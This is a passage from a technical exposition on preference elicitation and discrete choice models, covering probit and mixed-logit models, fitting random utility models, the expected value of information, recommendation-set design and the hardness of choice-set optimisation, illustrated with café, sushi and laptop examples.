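Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that the growth in n and ε is close to the best possible. A method that fixes in advance how often it asks about each triple must include every pair of items in a number of questions proportional to 1/ε². For 200 dishes, finding every covariance to within 0.0125 with 95% confidence takes at least about two million answers. By comparison, a logit model of 200 dishes has only 199 unknowns, and Rank Centrality can estimate them from a number of comparisons proportional to n log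 n.

In their experiments, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted the models by maximum likelihood instead of using this estimator. They took six items that a person had rated or ranked, gave the model that person's ranking of four, and had it predict which of the other two the person preferred. The table shows the median percentage of correct predictions.

| Data | Logit | Probit fitted to pairs | Probit fitted to best-of-three choices |
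|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal means, random correlations | 50 | 51 | 67 |
| Simulated, random means and correlations | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Ten types of sushi | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| MovieLens, films with over 50,000 ratings | 59 | 55 | 59 |
| Netflix, films with over 150,000 ratings | 61 | 56 | 61 |

In the first simulation, the probit model fitted to pairs did hardly better than guessing, as the theory predicts. On real data, the probit model fitted to best-of-three choices outperformed the one fitted to pairs in all 16 tests. But in 14 of them it matched the plain logit model, which ignores the four ranked items and makes the same prediction for everyone. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that differences in average popularity are large in these datasets, so knowing the correlations adds little.

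The probit model fitted to pairs did worse than the logit model on all the real data. In simulations with no correlation, it estimated correlations anyway, and in other simulations the result depended on where the fitting algorithm started. An analyst with only anonymous pairwise data is therefore better off assuming no correlation than trying to estimate it.

Correlations matter more for choosing a menu than these scores suggest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used the fitted models to pick the two types of sushi that would give people the highest expected utility if each person ate their favourite of the two. Using the logit model, they got fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular, but largely with the same people. Using the probit model fitted to best-of-three choices, they got one of these and sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike. This second menu included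 the favourite sushi of more people in the test data.

### Mixtures of logits

Varied tastes can also be described by dividing the population into groups, each with its own logit model. Here too, pairs can fail to reveal the differences in taste. Suppose the café has two equally large groups of customers. The first gives curry, soup and salad weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the second gives them weights of 1, 2 and 4. The groups' preferences cancel out in every pair. For example, curry beats soup with probability 2/3 in the first group and 1/3 in the second, for an average of 1/2. The pairwise results are therefore the same as if everyone liked all three dishes equally.

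The difference shows up on the full menu, where curry and salad each get 36% of the orders and soup gets 29%, because soup is nobody's favourite. In *Learning a mixture of two multinomial logits* (2018), Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins proved that choices from sets of two and three items are enough to recover the weights of two equally large groups, however many items there are. Tang extended the analysis to groups of unequal size in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020), showing that the weights can be recovered in all but a negligible set of cases.

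If the number of groups is unlimited, no fixed set size is enough to tell all populations apart. With enough groups, a mixture of logits can come as close as we like to any distribution over rankings. For every k, there are two populations that choose identically from all menus of fewer than k dishes but differently from a menu of k.

### One person with several priorities

Tastes can also conflict within one person. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who are asked how an automated rule should make decisions, such as which patient should receive a kidney. Usually, people are shown one case at a time and asked which of two outcomes is better. Flanigan and Si argue that this method can miss people's priorities for the rule as a whole.

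For example, suppose a café manager wants two regulars, Ann and Ben, to get the window table equally often on Monday and Tuesday. Who should get it on Monday? If Ben gets it on Tuesday, the answer is Ann, and if Ann gets it on Tuesday, the answer is Ben. Flanigan and Si write the strength of priority j for outcome y over y′ in case x as

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'}),$$

where F is a rule for all the cases, $F_{x \to y}$ is the same rule with its outcome in case x changed to y, and $u_j$ measures how well a rule satisfies the priority. In the example, Δ is positive for one Tuesday outcome and equally negative for the other. A manager who gives them equal weight has no preference about Monday, and for the same reason none about Tuesday. A learner would conclude that the manager does not care and might give Ann the table on both days. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities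 leave no trace at all in such answers, even if the learner knows that they might exist.

Adding more guests to the question about Monday would not help. Asking the manager to compare two complete schedules would, because "Ann, then Ben" is clearly better than "Ann, then Ann". The problem is therefore that each option covers only one case, and a question with two options can solve it if each option is a complete rule. But the number of complete rules grows exponentially with the number of cases. With two guests and thirty days, there are about a billion possible schedules.

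Even when a person can judge each case separately, their priorities can conflict. A customer choosing between curry and salad may have strong reasons of taste for one and of health for the other, while a customer choosing between two similar soups has hardly any reason to prefer either. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two sides, so it gives about even odds in both cases. Flanigan and Si score the evidence for each option separately, as $s^+$ and $s^-$. If $s^+ + s^-$ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum is large but the difference is small relative to it, the person is conflicted and, when forced to choose, may do so arbitrarily or use a shortcut.

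Their remedy is to let people say they cannot decide. In simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed. It helps because a near-tie is very informative. In the earlier flavour and healthiness example, preferring curry to soup shows only that the customer's flavour weight is above 4/7, while calling them equally good shows that it is close to 4/7. Adding a third answer also takes less of the respondent's time than adding more options. But real people may use "I can't decide" to avoid thinking about a difficult question.

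### Fitting a distribution over rankings

The correlated probit and the mixture of logits restrict how tastes can vary, but the most general random utility model does not. In that model, each person ranks all n items and picks the available item they rank highest. The model assigns a probability to each of the n! possible rankings.

Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates*, fit such a model with a linear program. ("RUM" stands for random utility model, and a slate is an option set.) Let $q_S(i)$ be the observed share of people who choose i from the set S, let π(S) be the item in S that ranking π places highest, and let $p_\pi$ be the probability of that ranking. The program is

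$$\min \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{i \in S} e_{S,i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Bigl| \sum_{\pi:\, \pi(S) = i} p_\pi - q_S(i) \Bigr| \le e_{S,i},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of option sets in the data, and the probabilities $p_\pi$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Each $e_{S,i}$ is the error in one predicted share. The program minimises the total error per set, averaged over the sets. This total can be anything from 0 to 2.

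Suppose 40% of the café's customers choose curry over soup. When salad is also on the menu, 60% order curry, 40% order soup and nobody orders salad. No distribution over rankings can produce these shares, because anyone who likes curry best of the three also prefers it to soup, so adding salad cannot raise curry's share. One of the best fits has half of the customers ranking curry first and half ranking soup first. On each menu, the predicted shares of curry and soup are both wrong by 0.1. These errors add up to 0.2 per menu, so the average error across the two menus is 0.2.

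The program has one variable for every ranking, which makes it too large to write down for 20 dishes. But every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value in which variables and constraints trade places. We can read this dual as the search for a points system that proves the data cannot fit well. It gives a number of points, $\Delta_{S,i}$, for choosing item i from set S:

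$$\max\; c - \sum_{S,\,i} q_S(i)\, \Delta_{S,i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{S} \Delta_{S,\pi(S)} \ge c \ \text{ for every ranking } \pi,$$

with every $\Delta_{S,i}$ between $-1/|\mathcal{S}|$ and $1/|\mathcal{S}|$. In words, a person who follows any fixed ranking must collect at least c points in total. If the observed choices collect fewer than c points on average, the difference is a lower limit on the error of every random utility model.

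The following points work for the café.

| Menu | Curry | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, soup | 1/2 | −1/2 | – |
| Curry, soup, salad | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Customers who rank curry first score 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 points, and those who rank soup first also score 0. Customers who rank salad first score 1 or 0, depending on whether they prefer curry or soup. No ranking scores less than 0, so c = 0. The observed choices score 0.4 × 1/2 − 0.6 × 1/2 = −0.1 points on the short menu and another −0.1 on the long one, for a total of −0.2. This is 0.2 below c, so no random utility model fits better than the one above.

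### Finding the ranking with the fewest points

The dual has few variables but one constraint per ranking. As with purchases of bundles, a separation oracle avoids listing them all. Given a points system, it looks for the ranking that collects the fewest points. If even that ranking collects at least c, all the constraints hold.

When every option set is a pair, each pair adds points depending on which of its two items ranks higher. Finding the ranking with the fewest points is then a weighted version of the minimum feedback arc set problem, where the goal is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. According to Chierichetti and colleagues, the earlier paper *RUMs from head-to-head contests* (Almanza and others, 2022) used an approximate solution to this problem to fit random utility models to pairwise data in polynomial time.

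With sets of k items, the points depend on which item in the set ranks highest, and a graph cannot represent this because each edge joins only two items. Chierichetti and colleagues use a hypergraph, in which an edge can join any number of items. Each option set is an edge with a penalty for each possible winner, and the task is to find the ranking with the lowest total penalty. The version for pairs is a special case of this problem and is NP-hard, so this problem is NP-hard too.

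To approximate it, they divide the ranking into a fixed number of blocks and decide only which block each item belongs to. With ten blocks and 100 dishes, each block holds about ten dishes. The blocks determine the winner of a set unless two or more items tie for the highest block in that set. With ten blocks and a large catalogue, such ties occur in about 10% of pairs and 23% of sets of five, and using more blocks makes them rarer. A known randomised algorithm gives approximate solutions to this standard kind of assignment problem. For fixed k and accuracy, the whole procedure takes time proportional to nᵏ log n.

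With an approximate oracle, the ellipsoid method can find the smallest possible error to within any fixed δ. The oracle returns only polynomially many rankings during this search, so the computer can then find the model itself by solving the original linear program with those rankings alone. The model's average error is at most δ above the best possible.

### Why this is polynomial only for fixed k

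The total running time is $n^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows in proportion to the menu size k. Some of this growth is unavoidable because the algorithm needs the choice shares for every set of size k. A catalogue of 100 dishes has 4,950 pairs, about 75 million sets of five and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Even reading the shares for all sets of ten would be impractical, and collecting them would take several answers for each set.

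Chierichetti and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot manage with fewer sets if it must choose all its sets of size k in advance and predict every set of that size well. Suppose everyone has the same ranking, with a random group of k dishes at the bottom. Every other menu of k dishes includes a better dish, so people choose from the bottom group only when the menu consists of exactly those k dishes. An algorithm that has not asked about that menu can only guess which dish people would order from it, and its expected error is at least 2 − 2/k, or 1.6 out of a maximum of 2 for menus of five. If the algorithm asks about only 10% of the menus, it misses this one with probability 90%.

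This example depends heavily on its restrictions. If the questioner can also use pairs, comparing the dishes in the bottom group with each other reveals the best of them. If the questioner must use menus of k but can choose each one after seeing the previous answers, they can keep replacing the winning dish, as in the wine example. For 100 dishes and menus of five, this reaches the bottom group after 96 menus. The bound is also on the error for the worst single menu, while the linear program minimises the average error over all menus. It is an open question how much adaptive questioning can help when people have different rankings.

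### How well a faster method fits real choices

Chierichetti and colleagues used a heuristic, adapted from Almanza and others, that builds up a list of rankings. They did not implement the polynomial-time algorithm.

1. Start with a single ranking.
2. Solve the linear program using only the rankings on the list. This also produces a points system.
3. Look for a ranking that collects fewer than c points under this system. If there is one, add it to the list and return to the second step. Otherwise, stop.

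For most of the data, they used an exact method for the search in the third step. It finds the best ranking of every subset of the items, from smallest to largest. To rank a subset, it tries each item at the top, adds the points from the sets that this item then wins, and looks up the best ranking of the rest. This takes on the order of nᵏ2ⁿ steps. With sets of five, that is about a billion steps for 12 items and about 26 million billion for 30. For the largest catalogue, with 16 items, they instead started from random rankings and moved one item at a time as long as this lowered the points. That search is faster but can miss a ranking that should be on the list.

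They tested the heuristic on sushi rankings, two sets of travel choices and five elections. The table shows some results for sets of five. The fitting error is the average error that the linear program minimises. The prediction error is the root-mean-square error in the predicted choice shares for held-out data. The classifier is a standard machine learning method that also uses a logit formula but is not a random utility model.

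| Data | Items | Fitting error, rankings | Fitting error, logit | Prediction error, rankings | Prediction error, logit | Prediction error, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0798 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| Travel to work | 6 | 0.0035 | 0.0338 | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| Travel to shops | 8 | 0.0017 | 0.0321 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Election A9 | 12 | 0.0080 | 0.0844 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.069 |
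| Election A81 | 11 | 0.0535 | 0.1540 | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.166 |

The heuristic fits the data much better than the logit model and needs few rankings. For sushi, it used 916 of the 3.6 million possible rankings. Its nearly perfect fit there is unsurprising because the choices came from complete rankings. For election A81, its fitting error was 0.0535, close to the lower limit of 0.0521 that can be proved for every random utility model using a points system.

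The better fit led to only slightly better predictions. Across seven datasets and sets of two to five items, the heuristic predicted held-out choices better than the logit model in 17 of 28 cases, and better than the classifier in only five. Predicting the same shares as in the training data often worked almost as well as the heuristic. A model that can use any ranking can also fit chance patterns in a small sample, and the more rigid logit model is less prone to this.

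In all eight datasets, some random utility model reproduced the pairwise shares exactly, but with sets of five, the points systems provided proof that no such model could do so in six of the eight. This does not mean that people's choices violated random utility, because small samples produce irregular shares even if the model is right. In the elections, many voters ranked only some candidates, so the shares for different sets came from different groups of voters. For the travel data, the researchers had to construct most of the sets by leaving unchosen options out of larger ones, which can introduce a bias.

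### Without the random utility assumption

A random utility model links people's choices from different sets. If 60% of customers prefer curry to soup, at most 60% can order curry from any menu that includes both. These links also let the model be compressed into a short list of rankings. Chierichetti and colleagues cite their earlier proof that, for any random utility model, such a list reproduces the choice shares on every set of up to k items to within a total error of ε. For n items in total, the list's length is proportional to k log n/ε². For 20 dishes, menus of up to five and an error of 0.1, that is about 1,500 rankings, ignoring the constant.

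If we drop the random utility assumption without replacing it, these connections disappear. Customers may prefer curry to soup, order soup when salad is added, and go back to curry when pizza is added too. We then can't infer the choice shares on one menu from those on other menus, so the only way to learn them is to offer that menu to enough people. A catalogue of n dishes has 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of two or more, so each additional dish roughly doubles the number of menus. For 20 dishes, the questioner would have to learn about 9.4 million independent shares.

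No algorithm can recover the missing information, because it is not in the data. A questioner who doubts that people have stable rankings therefore has to assume some other structure, such as the single order of options that Kleinberg and colleagues used to model a diner who always chooses the middle-priced wine.

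## Choosing which option set to show next

The customer has to wait while the computer chooses the next option set. A computer that evaluates a million sets per second can check all 4,950 pairs of 100 dishes in about five milliseconds, but it needs 75 seconds for the 75 million sets of five and 200 days for the 17 trillion sets of ten.

The computer also needs a measure of how good a question is. One measure could be how much the answer reveals about the customer's utilities, but Vendrov and colleagues point out that often only a small part of this information affects the recommendation. If a customer is certain to order one of two curries, the café gains nothing by asking about desserts.

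### The expected value of information

The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is the amount by which its answer should improve the recommendation. Suppose the questioner's belief about a customer is a probability distribution over utility functions u. Without further questions, the best recommendation is the option with the highest expected utility. After the customer chooses i from the set S, the questioner updates the belief and may recommend something else. Averaging over the possible answers gives

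$$\text{EVOI}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} P(i \mid S)\, \max_y E[u(y) \mid i \text{ chosen from } S] \; - \; \max_y E[u(y)].$$

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) illustrates this with a shop that sells four laptops. Half of the customers are video editors, whose utility for a laptop is its speed score, and half are travellers, whose utility is its battery score.

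| Laptop | Battery | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

If the shop asks nothing, it should recommend B or C, for an expected utility of 0.55. If it first asks whether the customer prefers B or C, an editor picks B and the shop recommends A, while a traveller picks C and the shop recommends D. Either way the customer gets a utility of 1, so the question's expected value of information (EVOI) is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

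This calculation is myopic because it assumes the shop will make its recommendation right after the answer. Planning further ahead is much harder. A plan for two pairwise questions about 100 dishes consists of a first pair and a second pair for each of the two possible answers, so there are 4,950³, or about 121 billion, plans. The myopic measure can also undervalue a question. If no single answer would change the recommendation, the EVOI is zero, even if several such answers together would.

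### Why a good recommendation set is a good question

Shops often show a customer a set S of several products and let the customer choose one. Let R(S) be the expected utility of the customer's choice, and let Q(S) be the expected utility of the best single product the shop can recommend after seeing that choice. Q(S) is the sum in the EVOI formula, so the set with the highest Q also has the highest EVOI.

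A set can be much better as a question than as a recommendation. B and C together have Q = 1 but R = 0.6, because the customer has to take one of two mediocre laptops. B and C have the highest expected utilities individually, but they form the worst pair to recommend. The best pair to recommend is A and D, with R = 1.

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if customers choose without error, the set of k options that has the highest R also has the highest Q.

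1. For every set S, Q(S) is at least R(S). Once the customer has chosen an option, the shop can recommend that option or a better one.
2. Replace each option in S by the shop's best recommendation after a customer has chosen it, and call the new set S′. For example, B and C become A and D. R(S′) is at least Q(S), because a customer who sees all of S′ can choose the option that the shop would have recommended, or one they like better.
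3. Let S* be the set with the highest R, and suppose that some other set S had a higher Q. Then R(S′) ≥ Q(S) > Q(S*) ≥ R(S*), so S′ would be a better recommendation than S*, which is impossible.

A shop that shows k products therefore doesn't have to choose between selling and learning, at least for the next step. The converse of the theorem is false, since all six pairs of laptops have Q = 1 but only the pair of A and D has R = 1.

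The second step still works if S contains imaginary products, since S′ contains only real ones. So the shop can never gain by asking about imaginary products.

The theorem also saves computation, because finding R requires only the utilities of the options in the set, while finding Q requires searching the whole catalogue for the best recommendation after each possible answer. With n items, this makes an exhaustive search about n times faster, but the search still has to go through every set of size k.

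### Greedy search and query iteration

A greedy algorithm starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds the option that raises R the most. For sets of five from 100 dishes, it evaluates 490 sets instead of all 75 million.

This works well because R is submodular when customers choose without error. A new option helps only those customers who prefer it to everything already in the set, and a larger set leaves fewer of them. For non-negative utilities, a standard theorem then guarantees that the greedy set has at least

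$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the highest possible R. This is 75% for pairs and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for large sets. With the laptops, the greedy algorithm first picks B or C and then D or A, and reaches R = 0.8 out of a possible 1.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies to the total utility, not to the improvement over asking nothing. Viappiani and Boutilier give another example, with five products scored on two features. A product's utility is w times its first score plus (1 − w) times its second, where w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

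| Product | First score | Second score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The best pair, products 1 and 4, has R = 0.674. The greedy algorithm is guaranteed at least 75% of this, or 0.506, which is less than the 0.55 that product 2 provides before any question is asked. The algorithm does much better than its guarantee here. It picks products 2 and 1, whose EVOI of 0.123 is almost as high as the best pair's 0.124.

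Query iteration is an even faster method that repeats the replacement step from the proof. Suppose it starts with products 1 and 3.

1. Customers with w below 1/6 choose product 3, which is also the best recommendation for them. The others choose product 1, but the best recommendation for them is product 2. The new pair is 2 and 3.
2. Customers with w below 0.38 now choose product 3, and the best recommendation for them is product 1. For those who choose product 2, the best recommendation is product 4. The new pair is 1 and 4.
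3. Customers who choose product 1 or 4 should get exactly that product, so the pair no longer changes and the search stops.

The EVOI rises from 0.072 to 0.112 and then to 0.124. The method can stop at a set that isn't the best, so the starting set matters.

The table shows how many seconds each method took to find a set in Viappiani and Boutilier's experiments. Query iteration started from the best options for randomly sampled utility functions.

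| Catalogue | Items | Set size | Exhaustive search for the highest R | Greedy | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 81 | 5 | 289.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Student rentals | 187 | 3 | 97.95 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Boston houses | 506 | 2 | 41.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Boston houses | 506 | 7 | – | 0.13 | 0.03 |

These times do not include updating the belief, which the program represented by 50,000 sampled utility functions. An ordinary update took less than a second, but every four to eight questions the program had to draw new samples, which took 30 to 60 seconds. With catalogues of this size, updating the belief is now slower than choosing the question.

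When simulated renters compared two flats at a time without error, questions chosen by the faster greedy method worked almost as well as those chosen by exhaustive search. With the greedy method, 10 to 15 questions were usually enough to find the best flat.

Viappiani and Boutilier also prove a version of the theorem for questioners who have a range of possible utility functions but no probabilities for them. Such a questioner can minimise the maximum regret, which is the most utility the customer could lose by following the recommendation instead of choosing the best option. In the rental catalogue, a fast heuristic reduced the maximum regret to zero after about 35 questions with sets of three and about 20 with sets of five. For configurable products with over 5,000 possible versions on average, finding the best set of five took 742 seconds, while the heuristic took 0.2.

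### What noise does to the theorem

The theorem still holds if the customer sometimes makes mistakes, picking each option other than their favourite with the same small probability. The best recommendation set of at most k options is then still the best question with at most k options. However, a larger set can now have a lower R, because each added option is one more that the customer may pick by mistake.

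With logit noise, the two problems can have different solutions, but Viappiani and Boutilier bound the difference. Let the choice probabilities be proportional to $e^{\gamma u}$, so that a higher γ means fewer mistakes. If one of two options is better by z, a customer's expected loss from choosing between them with noise is

$$\frac{z}{1 + e^{\gamma z}}.$$

The loss is small when z is small, because the mistake hardly matters, and also when z is large, because the mistake is rare. It never exceeds 0.279/γ. For sets of k options, the maximum is

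$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{\gamma}\, L\left(\frac{k-1}{e}\right),$$

where L is the Lambert W function, the inverse of $x e^x$. This is about 0.46/γ for three options and 1.10/γ for ten. The highest R under logit noise is at most $\Delta_k$ below the highest Q, so the best recommendation set is also within $\Delta_k$ of the best question.

A utility difference of $\Delta_2$ is so small that a customer choosing between two options that far apart picks the worse one 43% of the time, but the value of a question can be even smaller. In the example with five products and γ = 1, the best pair to recommend is 1 and 2, and the best pair to ask about is 3 and 4. Asking about 1 and 2 has an EVOI of 0.005, compared with 0.020 for 3 and 4, so using the recommendation set as the question provides only a quarter of the possible benefit. The bound of 0.279 is far too loose to rule this out. With γ = 10, products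 1 and 4 are the best pair for both purposes.

In simulations, the greedy algorithm usually found the best item even though it ignored noise in the answers when choosing questions. With the Boston houses and noisier answers, it got stuck on a worse house in a few runs, and query iteration did better. The theoretical guarantee therefore isn't enough to decide which method to use when answers are unreliable.

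### Catalogues too large to scan

Greedy search and query iteration both go through the catalogue at least once for every question. This is impossible if the options are all the computers a customer could assemble from a list of parts, or all the meals within a budget. Even when the catalogue is small enough to list, going through it may take too long. According to Vendrov and colleagues, evaluating the EVOI of one set takes a number of steps proportional to Nmk², where N is the number of items, m is the number of sampled utility functions and k is the number of options in the set. For a pair from a million products and 1,000 samples, Nmk² is four billion.

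*Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) presents SetMargin, a method that needs neither the catalogue nor the large sample of utility functions. It keeps only k candidate lists of feature weights and finds them together with k products by solving one integer program. Each list should fit the customer's earlier answers and give its own product a higher utility than the other k − 1. The program maximises the smallest of these utility differences, called the margin, while allowing some contradictory answers at a penalty. With k = 2, comparing the two products divides the remaining possible weights fairly evenly, like the third question in the earlier flavour and healthiness example.

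The program has to multiply unknown weights by unknown product features, which a linear solver cannot do directly. But each feature is either present or absent, so the product is either the weight or zero, and a few linear constraints can express this. The main approximation is to represent all the questioner's beliefs about the customer with k utility functions and no probabilities.

Teso and colleagues compared SetMargin with three Bayesian methods on catalogues of 27 and 256 products. When simulated customers cared about all the features, SetMargin's recommendations were as good as those of the Bayesian methods and took a fraction of the computing time. When customers were indifferent to 80% of the features, SetMargin also needed fewer questions, because it penalises large weights and so favours utilities that depend on few features. With over 700,000 possible computers to choose from,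 a task the Bayesian methods could not handle, SetMargin needed 50 to 70 questions on average to find one within 10% of the best.

These experiments also show that the value of larger sets depends on whether one counts rounds or comparisons. SetMargin required a comparison of every pair in each set, so a set of four took six comparisons. With sets of three or four, it reached good recommendations in fewer rounds than with pairs, but pairs needed the fewest comparisons in total.

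The Choice Perceptron, whose learning rule corrects the weights after each choice, selects its option sets more simply. In round t, its first product is the one with the highest utility under the current weights w. It chooses the other products, $y_2$ to $y_k$, to maximise

$$\gamma \sum_{i=2}^{k} \lVert \phi(y_1) - \phi(y_i) \rVert_1 + (1 - \gamma) \sum_{i=2}^{k} w \cdot \phi(y_i), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{t},$$

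where φ(y) is the list of features of product y. The first sum measures how different the products are from $y_1$, and the second how good they seem to be. In the first round only the difference counts. By the tenth, it has a weight of 10%.

Dragone and colleagues derive this rule from their regret bound. The bound improves when the customer's choice is expected to be much better than the rejected products. The algorithm cannot calculate this without knowing the true weights, so it uses the distance between the products' features instead. This keeps the optimisation simple, but it may lead to questions about differences the customer doesn't care about. Viappiani and Boutilier similarly object that such measures of diversity don't account for the system's beliefs about the customer.

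The Choice Perceptron's simplicity lets it handle more complicated products, such as the trips between ten cities. SetMargin would have needed about 300 yes-or-no variables for these trips, and Dragone and colleagues found problems of that size too slow to solve while a customer waits.

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, keep a probability distribution over the weights but ask only pairwise questions. They measure the expected regret of recommending x instead of y by

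$$\text{PER}(x, y) = E\left[\max\{0,\, u(y) - u(x)\}\right].$$

Cases in which x is better than y count as zero, so they don't offset the losses. The best challenger to x is the option y with the highest expected regret, PER(x, y). The method picks the option whose highest expected regret is lowest, and the customer compares it with its best challenger. With the four laptops, B has an expected regret of 0.2 relative to A, 0.05 relative to C and 0.25 relative to D. C's highest expected regret is also 0.25, while A's and D's are 0.475. B and C tie for the lowest, so the method can pick B and have the customer compare it with D.

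To do this without listing the options, the computer starts with a short list of challengers and repeats two steps.

1. Find the option whose highest expected regret relative to the challengers on the list is lowest.
2. Search all the feasible options for the best challenger to that option. If it is already on the list, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to the first step.

Each step requires solving an integer program. To keep these programs small, Bourdache and colleagues approximate the distribution over weights with 100 samples, which they group into 20 clusters.

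They tested the method on selecting from 100 items with a weight limit of half the total weight. For any selection, either it or the set of items left out is within the limit, so about half of the 2¹⁰⁰ selections are feasible. The computer took about four seconds between questions. After at most 15 questions, the recommendation had on average at least 98% of the highest possible utility when 16% of the simulated answers were wrong, and at least 96% when 24% were wrong. A method that treated every answer as correct never exceeded 94% in the tests with 24% errors. So few questions were enough partly because the utility function had only five unknown weights.

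Vendrov and colleagues still optimise the EVOI, but temporarily allow imaginary products with any combination of feature values. This lets the computer improve a question gradually instead of jumping from one real product to another. It adjusts the features of the k options in the question, and of the k products it would recommend, one for each possible answer, in whatever direction raises the estimated EVOI. With 50 features, a pairwise question means adjusting 200 numbers, regardless of the catalogue's size. Penalties keep the imaginary products close to real ones, since otherwise a laptop could have unlimited speed and battery life.

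At the end, the computer has to replace the imaginary options with real ones. In one version, it takes the sampled customers who would choose each imaginary option and picks the real product with the highest average utility for them. This is the replacement step from query iteration, so if customers choose without error, the real set is at least as good a question as the imaginary one. The search can still stop at a question that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall.

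Vendrov and colleagues report recommendations about as good as those of the best methods that use only real products, and Bourdache and colleagues say the approach can handle hundreds of thousands of alternatives. The final replacement goes through the whole catalogue once, so in this form the approach does not scale to the 2⁹⁹ selections in the previous example. The same optimisation can also produce questions about a few features, such as whether the customer would prefer a faster laptop or one with longer battery life. These are easier to answer than questions about complete products.

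### Planning all the questions in advance

With the methods so far, the questioner waits for each answer before choosing the next question. If a thousand people answer at the same time, the questioner has to plan the whole survey in advance. D-optimal design sets how often to ask each question so that the answers determine the feature weights as precisely as possible overall.

For a set S of options with feature lists $x_i$, one can measure the information from a ranking by the matrix

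$$A_S = \sum_{i < j \,\in\, S} (x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^\top.$$

If $\pi_S$ is the share of questions that use S, a D-optimal design maximises

$$\log \det M, \qquad M = \sum_S \pi_S A_S.$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Suppose one pair of dishes differs only in flavour, by 1, and another differs only in healthiness, also by 1. If 90% of the questions use the flavour pair, the determinant is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An even split gives 0.25, the highest possible value. Using only the flavour pair gives zero, because the answers provide no information about the weight on healthiness.

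The Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds such a design in small steps. At each step, it scores every set by $\text{tr}(M^{-1} A_S)$, which is high when the set provides information that the current design lacks, and moves some of the questions to the highest-scoring set. With the 90–10 split, the flavour pair scores 1.1 and the healthiness pair scores 10, so the algorithm moves questions to the healthiness pair. In the best design, no set scores more than the number of features, which here is two.

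Finding the highest-scoring set normally requires scoring every set. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a randomised Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which scores only a random sample of the sets of size K in each step. A sample of 1,000 out of 75 million sets almost certainly includes at least one from the top 1%. But the top 1% contains about 750,000 sets, and the best of them may score much higher than any in the sample, so the algorithm may need many more steps than if it scored every set. It also cannot confirm that the final design is optimal without scoring all the sets.

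The goal of D-optimal design, unlike that of EVOI, is to estimate all the weights well, including those that would not change any recommendation. This suits a questioner who needs to rank a whole catalogue or predict choices for many purposes, but it can waste questions when the aim is to find one good dish for one customer.

### When designing a set is hard even with known preferences

Fitting a multinomial logit model is easy because its log-likelihood is concave, but designing a set of options can be hard even when there is nothing left to learn about the people who will choose from it. Viappiani and Boutilier cite a proof by Price and Messinger that finding the best recommendation set is NP-hard if the set size can grow with the catalogue. The difficulty comes from combining the favourites of many possible customers.

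A related problem is choosing which options to add to a set so that people's choices become more alike. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, prove that finding the best options to add is NP-hard, even for two people who both follow the multinomial logit model.

An example shows where the difficulty comes from. Ann gives curry a weight of 6 and soup a weight of 4, so she chooses curry 60% of the time. Ben gives them weights of 3 and 1, so he chooses curry 75% of the time. The café can add other dishes, to which Ann and Ben assign the same weights. Suppose it wants to minimise the total difference between their choice probabilities for curry and soup.

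| Total weight of the added dishes | Ann: curry, soup | Ben: curry, soup | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 40% | 75%, 25% | 30 points |
| 1 | 55%, 36% | 60%, 20% | 22 points |
| 2 | 50%, 33% | 50%, 17% | 17 points |
| 3 | 46%, 31% | 43%, 14% | 20 points |
| 4 | 43%, 29% | 38%, 13% | 21 points |

The difference is smallest when the added weight is exactly 2. If the weights of all the available dishes add up to 4, the café must find out whether some of them add up to exactly 2, half the total. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method for choosing the dishes would also solve it, so choosing them is hard even though the café knows every weight and can quickly calculate the choice probabilities for any given menu.

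The problem is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers. Tomlinson and Benson also developed approximation algorithms for the general case and found that these worked well on real choice data.
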